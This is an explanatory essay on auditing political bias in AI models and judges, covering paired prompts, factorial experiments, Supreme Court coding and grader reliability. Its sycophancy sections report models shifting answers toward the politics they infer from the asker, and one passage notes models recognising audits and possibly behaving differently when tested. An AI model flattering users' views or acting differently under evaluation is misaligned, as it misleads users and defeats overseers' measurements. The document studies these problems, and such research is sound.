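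The measure of opposing perspectives can also hide unequal treatment. A model that adds caveats to half of each side's essays gets the same average as one that adds them to every conservative essay and no liberal ones. The even-handedness grader may detect that the caveats make one essay less persuasive, but it isn't instructed to compare the two essays' caveats directly. Publishing separate figures for each side would show whether a model adds caveats to one side's essays more often.

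Anthropic acknowledges other limits. The test focuses mainly on American politics and weights all topics equally, regardless of how much the public cares about them. It also examines only one answer to one short prompt, so it would miss a model that writes two equally good first drafts but, in later messages, helps one user improve the argument while urging the other to reconsider.

Some people also ask the model how to vote, and there may be no opposing request to compare with theirs. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week before the elections. About 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent, or roughly one for every fifty election conversations, asked whom or what to vote for.

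Such requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). In these low-profile contests, many voters know little about the options and may follow whatever recommendation they get. Even if Claude writes equally good campaign leaflets for both candidates, it could still recommend the same party's candidate to most people who ask.

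## Experiments that alter the case file or the person asking

Paired prompts give a model the same task on behalf of two political sides. Researchers can test judges in a similar way by writing the case file themselves. They give every judge the same documents except for a few details, which they vary at random to see which ones affect the decisions.

### One appeal in four versions

A factorial experiment changes several features of a case independently and tries every combination. If two features each take two forms, there are four versions of the file, and the experiment is a 2 × 2 design. Researchers assign the versions at random, and each judge reads only one, because anyone who read two would see what had changed.

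Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, used this design to compare the influence of the law with that of something that shouldn't matter. They adapted a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief, had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked civilians. The deciding question was whether helping an army is a crime only if the help is "specifically directed" at the army's crimes.

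Some judges received a real precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, while the others received one that favoured reversing it. Spamann and Klöhn also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, regretted the war's violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

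Thirty-one US federal judges spent up to 55 minutes on the case. The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

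An experiment with 31 people can easily miss a moderate effect, but Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, ran a larger version with 299 judges in seven countries and could still barely detect any influence of precedent. Students are no substitute for judges in these experiments. When Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the original appeal to 91 American law students, the students followed the precedent and the defendant made no clear difference.

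### GPT-4o hears the appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the four versions of the same appeal, 25 times each. The trial judgment and the precedents were too long for the model to read in full, so it worked from its own summaries. The approximate rates below follow from the differences and regression results they report.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges upholding | Students upholding | GPT-4o runs upholding |
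|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Horvat (sympathetic) | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 88% | 61% | 72% |

To find the effect of one feature, a researcher changes it while holding the other constant, then averages the results. For GPT-4o, replacing Horvat with Vuković changes the rate by

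[(96 − 100) + (72 − 80)] / 2 = −6 points,

which is too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing the precedent that favours upholding with the one that favours reversing changes it by

[(80 − 100) + (72 − 96)] / 2 = −22 points.

The same calculation for the judges gives about +33 points for the defendant and +15 for the precedent, so the judges moved slightly in the wrong direction on the law. Spamann and Klöhn first reported 45 points for the defendant, not 33, but with so few judges, counting a handful of votes differently could explain the difference.

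Nearly all of the judges' apparent sympathy comes from one version of the case, in which the precedent favoured upholding Horvat's conviction but only 40 per cent of judges upheld it. When the precedent favoured reversal, the two defendants fared almost the same. Only about eight judges saw each version, so this pattern may be due to chance. The 31 judges are a small sample of a whole profession, whereas GPT-4o's 100 runs measure one model's behaviour fairly precisely but provide no evidence about other models.

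Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. The model still treated the two defendants alike, but it stopped following the precedent. An instruction meant to make a model even-handed may likewise have little effect on the behavior it targets and change something else.

Judges who were apparently swayed by the defendant gave purely legal reasons in their written explanations, so someone reading only the explanations would have missed the effect. An auditor who asks a model whether a party label influenced its answer has the same problem. Changing the label and comparing the answers gives better evidence than the model's own account.

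### A car accident and a cap on damages

American judges rarely hear appeals about war crimes, so Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an ordinary car accident case. A passenger's damages for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied.

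This experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design, with eight versions of the file. In half the versions, the judge sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the place of the accident. In the rest, the judge sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard of applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska (with both people living in the other state), and whether the injured passenger or the driver was more sympathetic, for example by making one of them a paramedic or a drug dealer.

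The judges reached the legally correct result 52 per cent of the time. They were not spread evenly over the eight versions, and their rate rises to 61 per cent if each version counts equally, which is the fairer figure to compare with GPT-5's. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each version 25 times with GPT-5, and it was correct in all 200 runs.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, and four other models scored between 75 and 92 per cent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored only 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. A score that looks random can therefore come from a consistent preference, which an auditor would find only by separating the results by condition.

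Neither the judges nor any of the models favoured the more sympathetic person. The judges did, however, avoid the cap on damages; 31 per cent applied it, while 46 per cent would have if they had all followed the law. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard, which fits the common view that a loose standard gives judges more freedom.

### When departing from the rule is sound

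Posner and Saran doubt that every departure in the experiment was a mistake, and they don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. South Dakota's standard lists several considerations, including where the injury happened and where the two people's relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. That seems a defensible reading of the standard, even though it counted as wrong in the experiment.

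Some judges may also have thought the cap unjust, because it would have left a badly injured woman with a third of the compensation a court had said she deserved for pain and suffering. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, including Kansas's in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. Legal realists, who think judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules, would see weighing that injustice as part of the job. Formalists would answer that a judge who dislikes a rule should still apply it. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

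The supposedly irrelevant feature may be relevant too. In the war-crimes appeal, a judge could arguably take Horvat's remorse as a sign that he never meant to help commit crimes. Horvat and Vuković also differed in nationality, so the experiment can't show which difference the judges responded to. And the precedent wasn't binding, so judges were free to disagree with it.

Researchers can test for even-handedness without deciding which answer is right. A judge who never applies the cap may be breaking the law, but she isn't partial, because she treats all plaintiffs the same way. The judges in the car accident study showed no sign of exempting sympathetic plaintiffs from the cap more often than unsympathetic ones.

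It is harder to say whether the judges favoured plaintiffs as a group. Klerman and Spamann describe the pattern as "some pro-plaintiff bias" in a summary that Lutzi (2023) published as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. But the plaintiff always wanted full damages and the defendant always wanted the cap, so the votes don't show whether the judges favoured plaintiffs or disliked caps. Paired prompts about party policies have the same problem, because a model's answers could reflect its view of the party or of the policy.

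GPT-5 reached the legally required answer every time, so sympathy can't have changed any of its decisions. But the model read the law as giving a clear answer in this case. The result shows little about what it would do when the law doesn't settle the answer, which is where a preference for one side could most easily affect the decision.

### Putting party into the case file

Neither experiment varied anyone's political party, so neither shows whether GPT-4o or GPT-5 is politically even-handed. A party label might change a model's decisions even if a defendant's remorse does not.

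*‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* reports an experiment that varied the politics of its cases, with 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. In one version of a case described in Tipping the Scales' *Those Ugly Debt Per Job Numbers*, a police officer tells an abortion clinic that a job applicant belongs to a pro-life group. In the other, the officer tells an anti-abortion centre that an applicant belongs to a pro-choice group. The public split along cultural lines, but judges with equally varied outlooks mostly reached the same results. Law students were almost as biased as the public.

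The students' result is a reason not to read too much into the war-crimes study, in which law students ignored sympathy for the defendant and followed precedent, and GPT-4o behaved much like them. If students can ignore such sympathy and still be swayed by the politics of a dispute, a model might do the same.

An auditor could test this with the ballot disputes that came before Judges Adams and Baker. The auditor would vary the candidate's party and the strength of the case, with signatures that clearly meet the legal requirement, clearly fail it, or are borderline. This 2 × 3 design produces six versions of the file. Varying the strength of the case is partly a check that the model is reading the file. If neither the signatures nor the party changes the model's decisions, the lack of a party effect is little evidence that it is even-handed. The borderline files matter most, because even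 a biased model may decide the clear ones correctly.

### Who the model thinks is asking

Judges may react to the people in a case, but researchers usually count the votes years later, so nothing about the researcher can have influenced the decision. Studies of court archives therefore largely avoid the interviewer effect, long known to survey researchers, in which people adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. Audits of chatbots may not avoid it, because a chatbot writes each answer for the person asking, who in an audit is the auditor.

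Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what it infers the asker wants. Training plausibly encourages it, because developers reward answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) measured how much this affects audits. In April 2026, they collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and from two sets of questions by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For 1,540 of the Pew questions, they also had Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

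Each answer received a score for its distance from each party's answers. Suppose a question has three options in order, and the model picks the first. If 60 per cent of Democrats chose the first option, 30 per cent the second and 10 per cent the third, Democrats are on average 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 steps from the model's answer. Dividing by the largest possible distance, two steps, gives 0.25. If Republicans' answers were the reverse, their distance would be 0.75, and the model's answer would count as closer to the Democrats'.

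Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 Pew questions that most divided the parties and asked them again with a short introduction. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another said "progressive Democrat" instead. The table shows the range across the six models.

| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody identified | 70–77% |
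| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

An introduction from a Republican moved all six models from the Democratic side of the midpoint to the Republican side, and moved five of the six right of centre on the Political Compass Test. An introduction from a university researcher who studies AI changed the share by no more than 5 points for any model.

The models moved much further for the Republican than for the Democrat. On average, their answers came 0.081 closer to Republicans' when a Republican asked and 0.010 closer to Democrats' when a Democrat asked. The direction of the difference is well supported, since it appeared in every model and in repeat runs. But the eightfold ratio is unreliable because the smaller number is so close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the shift for the Democrat was 0.000. The Republican introduction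 had only about three times the effect of the Democratic one when they measured the share of answers that were closer to Democrats'.

The models may shift more for Republicans than for Democrats because they already answer like Democrats and have little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel prefer this explanation to the idea that the models flatter conservatives more than progressives, and the ranges in the table support it. At the midpoints of those ranges, the Democratic share starts at 73.5 per cent, which leaves 26.5 points of room above it and 73.5 below. The Democratic introduction raises the share by 15.5 points and the Republican one lowers it by 45, so the models moved about equally far relative to the available room, at 58 and 61 per cent respectively.

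The models also still agreed with conservatives less, so a large shift towards someone's views does not mean that the models favour that person. Their answers to the Republican were closer to Republicans' answers on roughly 57 to 86 per cent of questions, while their answers to the Democrat were closer to Democrats' answers on 85 to 93 per cent.

Törnberg and Schimmel offer as further evidence for a ceiling that models that started further left moved further right (a correlation of 0.80). This evidence is weaker because there are only six models and the shift is calculated partly from the starting point. If the Republican introduction brought every model to the same position, those that started further left would have moved further whatever the reason.

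### What the default asker supposedly wants

A ceiling explains why the models moved so little to the left, but not why they started on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models answer as if the asker leans left, even when the asker gives no introduction. They took the 30 most divisive questions and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models picked the answer Democrats favour 75 per cent of the time and the one Republicans favour 11 per cent of the time. They picked the Democratic answer 87 per cent of the time when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat, and 19 per cent when the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican.

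In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to describe who was probably asking the questions. In 94 per cent of the descriptions, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format. Models can therefore easily recognise an audit made up of such questions.

It is less clear that the imagined researcher is on the left. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models put the asker at 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle. If a model treats the Democratic answer as correct, it might name that answer as the one even a neutral researcher wants. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that models' descriptions of their reasoning may not match what produces their answers.

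A more direct test is to present the asker as an ordinary person. When the question came from "an ordinary American", a retiree or a student doing civics homework, the answers stayed close to the starting point. The largest average move away from Democrats' answers was 0.035, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican on the same 30 questions. So the left lean doesn't disappear when the asker isn't a researcher. Some of it may still depend on who the model imagines is asking, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

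A model might also interpret "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. But they also introduced the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at the Center for American Progress, a progressive one. Those phrases are harder to mistake for an instruction to play a role, and the shifts they produced were smaller but had the same asymmetry.

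### Labels and opinions have different effects

People often reveal their politics by arguing a point rather than naming a party. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of identity and opinion separately. They gave 13 models short news items about policy and asked for comments. Some prompts described the user's political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", some included a first-person opinion, and some included both. Three AI graders scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

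Models that responded strongly to the type of user tended to respond weakly to the user's stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of 15.8 points between comments written for right-wing and left-wing types of user, but it moved against stated opinions, leaning left when the user argued for the right. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 4.6 points for user types and 10.3 for opinions. An audit that tested only opinions would have missed most of Kimi's sycophancy, and one that tested only user types would have underestimated Llama's.

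When users gave both a label and an opinion, the shift was usually close to the larger of the shifts each produced alone, not their sum. Labels also produced fewer obvious signs of bias, such as leaving out one side's facts, so users may find this slant harder to notice. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the AI graders' ratings correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings on a sample of 100 responses.

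### Asking ChatGPT from people's own accounts

ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and may infer someone's politics from them, even though few people declare their party when they ask a question. For the audit described on the CITP Blog, the Princeton researchers recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, just before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension used each person's own account to ask ChatGPT about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

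Each account received every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats are necessary because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. The two AI graders saw all four answers together in random order, without knowing which ones used memory. The effect of memory is

effect = average gap between answers with different settings − average gap between answers with the same setting.

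Suppose a grader scores the two answers with memory at 0 and −1 and both answers without it at 0. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives gaps of 0, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.5. The gap between the two answers with memory is 1 and the gap between the two without it is 0, which also average 0.5. The effect is zero because the answers differ no more between settings than within them.

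In the real data, personalised answers differed from the others by 0.12 standard deviations more than chance variation would produce, or about 0.1 points on the graders' seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The researchers say these results are preliminary and may change.

The average shift is small, though individual answers can change more. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The graders found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

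The study measures the effect of ChatGPT's memory rather than of anonymity, because a model can often access the user's name and approximate location even with memory off. An average shift towards the user's party could also hide a difference between the parties. If memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.15 for Democrats and 0.05 for Republicans, the average across equal numbers of each would be 0.10.

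These shifts are much smaller than the ones Törnberg and Schimmel found, but the two studies can't be compared directly because they tested different models in different ways. Törnberg and Schimmel used explicit labels and multiple-choice questions that divide the parties, while the Princeton study used whatever ChatGPT had stored in memory and let it answer at length. Answers moved towards the asker's side in both studies, which makes it more likely that sycophancy affects ordinary use, but the Princeton figures are the better guide to how large the effect is there.

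### Which askers and which product to test

An audit that uses only one asker can confuse sycophancy with partiality. Suppose an auditor requests equally difficult essays for each party and subtracts the quality of the Democratic essay from that of the Republican one. Write g_D for this gap when the asker is a Democrat and g_R when the asker is a Republican. Then

partiality = (g_D + g_R) / 2

sycophancy = (g_R − g_D) / 2.

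One model might write an essay for the asker's own party that is 2 points better than its essay for the other party. Its gaps are −2 for Democratic askers and +2 for Republican askers, so its partiality is 0 and its sycophancy is 2. Another model might write a better essay for the Democratic side by 2 points whoever asks. Its gaps are −2 and −2, so its partiality is −2 and its sycophancy is 0. An auditor who posed only as a Democrat would get −2 from both models and couldn't tell them apart. The auditor should publish both gaps as well as the averages, because a model that favors whichever side the asker is on can have a partiality of zero.

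At a minimum, an audit should therefore present each pair of requests as coming from a Democrat, from a Republican and from someone who reveals nothing about themselves. The two partisans should describe themselves in equally strong terms, since comparing a "conservative Republican" with a "moderate Democrat" would be unfair. Askers with non-political descriptions, such as a student or a retiree, are a useful check on the anonymous one, because no prompt is guaranteed to have a neutral effect on a model. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that some askers should state an opinion without a political label. If the product remembers earlier conversations, some askers should reveal their politics only there.

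Auditors usually send their prompts through an API, a connection that lets a program use a model directly. This makes it easy to test thousands of combinations and gives the auditor control over the model's entire input. But the API alone leaves out the product's hidden instructions (its system prompt), its memory and some of its tools. Törnberg and Schimmel used an API with no system prompt, so their results describe the models rather than the apps built on them.

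Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story, describes an October 2026 test in which researchers used the API to ask two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. They told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent. OpenAI replied that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit partly supports that reply, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright in it. However, the audit's users didn't forbid hedging, so the difference may come from the question as much as from the product.

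Studies of judges involve a similar trade-off. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2023) argue that we can plausibly learn much about real courts only from fairly realistic experiments with real judges. With models, researchers can use the API to isolate which cue causes a shift, then test the product to get a better measure of how large the shift is for users. Realism also matters because models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently when they do. In the car accident study, though, GPT-5 followed the law every time, even when told it was in an experiment.

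## Who decides whether an answer is slanted

An auditor who matches the prompts perfectly and tests the right product can still get a wrong result if the grader misjudges the answers. Pettys's dispute with Epstein and colleagues over free-speech cases was about this grading step. Directional coding means labelling each decision or answer as liberal or conservative. This reduces long texts to numbers, and any mistake in the labels affects every later calculation.

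### How coders label a Supreme Court vote

Most quantitative research on the Supreme Court relies on the Supreme Court Database, which Harold Spaeth created in the 1980s. Its coders decide what issue a case raises, then look up which side counts as liberal on that issue, rather than asking whether the decision feels liberal. Under the rules in the database's *Decision Direction*, a liberal vote favours the accused in a criminal case, the union against the employer, and the government against the taxpayer.

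Most of the rules match ordinary usage, but the exceptions can look arbitrary. In most disputes about due process, a vote against the government counts as liberal. But when the government takes someone's land, the liberal vote is for the government, unless the taking helps business. In a dispute between the president and Congress, the liberal vote is for the president, even when the president is a Republican and Congress is Democratic. The guide gives the legislative veto, a power of Congress to cancel executive actions, as an example of a subject with no agreed liberal side, but later lists it as conservative.

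Spaeth says in *Online Codebook* that he followed convention where he could, but that for many entries no convention existed, and he invites users to change any label in their own copies. He also gave priority to issues involving women and Native Americans in cases that concerned them, "because of current concerns".

Whether a ruling is labeled liberal or conservative can depend on which issue the case is assigned. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a health inspector hadn't violated the Constitution by entering a company's land without a warrant to check its smoke. That ruling is conservative if the case is about police-style searches and liberal if it is about natural resources. The Supreme Court Database records both issues, but a researcher who uses only the first will see a conservative decision. The criteria for identifying an issue are "hard to articulate", according to the database's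 description of the issue variable.

Shapiro (2009), in *Coding Complexity*, objects that the issue codes describe the policy setting of a dispute and leave out much of the law. She recoded a random sample of recent cases and found that the database omitted significant information about legal doctrine, especially on the courts' own powers and the structure of government. For example, a justice's vote against an environmental group may get the same label whether she thought the group had no right to sue or rejected its argument about pollution.

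A grader who records only which side an answer helped also leaves out the model's reason for giving it. For example, a model might refuse to write a conservative campaign leaflet because the user wants the leaflet to give a false polling date, not because of the party.

### When coders know what to expect

If a case could fall under either of two issues, a coder's expectations can influence the choice. *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database* (Harvey and Woodruff, 2013) compared cases that posed similar coding choices and found that the issue assigned to a case depended partly on who had won and on the known preferences of the Court at the time. Coders tended to choose issues that made a liberal Court's decisions count as liberal and a conservative Court's decisions count as conservative.

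A post on the political science blog Good Authority explains the mechanism with a 1969 case about two newspapers that had agreed to run part of their business jointly. A ruling for the newspapers would be labeled liberal if the coder classified the case as one about free speech, but conservative if the coder classified it as one about antitrust, which concerns unfair limits on competition. Once the coder has chosen the issue, the rules determine the label, so a check on whether coders applied the rules correctly would find nothing wrong.

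Spaeth coded most modern cases himself, a few days after each decision, so he almost certainly knew which justices had won. He was also a leading advocate of the theory that justices vote according to their political attitudes, and researchers use his labels to test that theory. This doesn't imply that he slanted the labels deliberately. But Harvey and Woodruff found that the database's labels overstated the influence of justices' preferences on outcomes and understated the influence of Congress, compared with measures they coded by objective criteria.

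### How labelling errors change a gap

Errors do different kinds of damage depending on whether they are related to the party or court under study. Suppose a coder flips each label with probability e, whoever made the decision. If p is the true share of liberal decisions, then

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

Subtracting one court's observed share from another's gives

observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

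With 10 per cent of labels wrong, a true gap of 20 points appears as 16. With 50 per cent wrong, the labels are no better than coin tosses and the gap disappears. Random errors like these shrink a gap but don't, on average, create one.

Errors that depend on the court can do either. The table compares two made-up courts that decide 100 cases each.

| True decisions and labelling errors | Court A labelled liberal | Court B labelled liberal | Observed gap |
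|---|---|---|---|
| A 60% liberal, B 40%; no errors | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Same courts; 10% of labels flipped at random | 58 | 42 | 16 |
| Both 50% liberal; no errors | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both 50% liberal; coder turns 5 of A's conservative decisions liberal and 5 of B's liberal decisions conservative | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| A 60% liberal, B 40%; coder turns 10 of A's liberal decisions conservative and 10 of B's conservative decisions liberal | 50 | 50 | 0 |

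In the fourth row, a coder who expects A to be liberal creates a 10-point gap by mislabelling only one case in twenty. In the last row, a coder who tries too hard to appear fair hides a real gap. Collecting more cases only makes the wrong figure more precise. Random errors are easier to correct, because a researcher who knows e can divide the observed gap by 1 − 2e.

### Asking a model for facts instead of a verdict

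Language models can now do this coding. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, used the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to code about 440,000 published federal appeals court opinions from 1892 to 2025. The job took about a week and cost about $3,000.

The researchers asked the model what the issue was, which party's interest mattered under the codebook, whether that party had brought the appeal, and how the appeal ended. A short program then used the answers to look up the decision's political label. They didn't ask the model directly whether a decision was liberal because it gives inconsistent answers when either outcome could sound liberal. For example, when an environmental group challenges a government regulation, a win for the group sounds liberal, but so does upholding the regulation. In early tests, the model also followed the codebook better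 when the prompt left out the words "liberal" and "conservative".

The resulting labels matched those of earlier human coders in 82 per cent of about 20,700 cases. If the other 18 per cent were labels flipped at random, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as about 13. But the mismatches weren't spread evenly, as the labels matched in 93 per cent of criminal cases and 67 per cent of labour cases, where unions can be on either side. Some of the mismatches are probably the human coders' errors, because the model's labels matched separate court records of how each appeal ended slightly more often than the coders' labels did (88.9 against 88.3 per cent).

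The model's labels also depended on the codebook. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec had the model code the same cases under the Supreme Court Database's rules and under a similar codebook for appeals courts. The two sets of liberal and conservative labels had an agreement score of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. Human coders who used the appeals codebook had scored 0.94 with one another. Part of the difference arises because some subjects get a label under only one of the codebooks.

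The method gives the model less opportunity to apply its own politics, but it doesn't remove the problem that Harvey and Woodruff found. The model still chooses the issue after reading an opinion that reveals the court, the date and the winner.

### When one model grades another

Graders of chatbot answers usually have more discretion than this. In Anthropic's paired-prompt test, the grader can't use a lookup table to decide which answer is more helpful. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic checked it by having OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a subsample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about the even-handedness of Meta's Llama 4.

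Anthropic's staff read the disputed answers and found that GPT-5 was a more lenient grader than Claude. GPT-5 passed some pairs in which one answer dodged the request, and it passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had noticeably deeper arguments or better evidence. Claude marked both kinds as failures. Anthropic concludes that Claude gives more weight to whether the two answers match in substance and presentation.

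Part of the disagreement may also be technical. Claude's verdicts come from probabilities, which weren't available for GPT-5, so Anthropic had to use GPT-5's stated verdicts and couldn't make the two graders equally strict.

An example helps to explain why the graders disagreed mainly about Llama 4. Suppose a lenient grader passes every fair pair and half of the lopsided ones. It would give a score of 99 per cent to a model that is even-handed on 98 per cent of pairs, and 83 per cent to one that is even-handed on 66 per cent, the score Claude gave Llama 4 in the full test. Lenient and strict graders give even-handed models similar scores because those models produce few lopsided pairs. A high score for a model known to be lopsided is therefore better evidence that a grader is lenient than a high score for an even-handed model.

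Many people object that a model shouldn't grade its own bias. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade Claude models, and OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade its own models. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 above itself, so crude favouritism doesn't seem to be the problem there.

Regrading by GPT-5 can detect a bias specific to Claude, but not one that the two models share. If a model treats "undocumented immigrants" as the neutral phrase and "illegal aliens" as a slanted one, it will use the first in its answers and won't mark it as slanted when grading. A grader from another company may do the same.

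### Asking readers which party an answer favours

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare AI models' answers in pairs and judge their political slant. The readers made about 180,000 judgements of answers from 24 models to prompts on 30 political topics.

Readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and they saw one widely used model that way on 24 of the 30 topics. Many Democrats agreed, which matters because they don't share a reason Republicans might have for seeing a left slant. Republicans might see even a centrist answer as left-wing because it is to the left of their own views.

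The researchers also found that language models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. This is direct evidence that an AI grader can't simply replace human readers, though newer graders may do better.

When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers saw less slant and were, on average, more interested in using the model again. The instruction seems to have worked by making the models use more ambivalent words. Readers' impressions can't show whether this made the answers more balanced or only made the same balance of arguments sound more tentative.

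### Equal approval as a definition of neutrality

An answer can also seem unslanted because it is empty, like a polite refusal that favours neither party but helps nobody. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a more demanding standard called maximum equal approval. On a controversial question, the same percentage of people on each side should say that the model's answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray compares this to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

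He rejects the alternative of training a model to have no effect on anyone's opinions. People sometimes should change their minds, and a model trained to prevent that might hide good arguments or even lie.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* on 20 American issues, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. They collected eight answers to each question. Five models each wrote one with minimal instructions, and GPT-5.4 also wrote one for each side and a "balanced" one, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

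Each of 7,434 people read four answers, each on a different issue, without knowing which model had written them. They gave their own position on each issue, then rated statements such as "I approve of this AI response" from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (1), with "agree" scored as 0.75.

If s₁ and s₂ are the average scores from the two sides, scoring takes two steps:

1. Discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
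2. From those, choose the answer with the smallest difference |s₁ − s₂|.

The discarding step matters because two low scores can also be equal. The table gives averages over all 20 issues. Its last column gives the number of issues on which each type of answer had the most equal scores of those on the frontier.

| Type of answer | Conservative side's approval | Liberal side's approval | Issues won |
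|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

Grok's default answers pleased liberals almost exactly as much as conservatives overall, but they never won an issue because both sides preferred the balanced answers on average. The equality came partly from averaging across issues, since Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on deportation and transgender athletes.

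Liberals rated the four other defaults higher than conservatives did. Both sides seem to use the scale in the same way, since each gave about 0.75 to a one-sided answer that argued its own case and just under 0.5 to one that argued the opposite. This is evidence against the explanation that conservatives distrust AI and would mark any answer down.

On average, readers' approval was less than 10 per cent lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side, but the gap reached 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on cutting police budgets. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

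Readers also rated an answer that argued only their own side as slightly fairer than a balanced one, though by no more than 2 per cent on average. Ratings for fairness, bias, approval and inclusion were closely correlated, so asking people about "fairness" instead of "approval" doesn't produce a more impartial judgement. The method works only because it requires approval from both sides, so one side's partisanship counters the other's.

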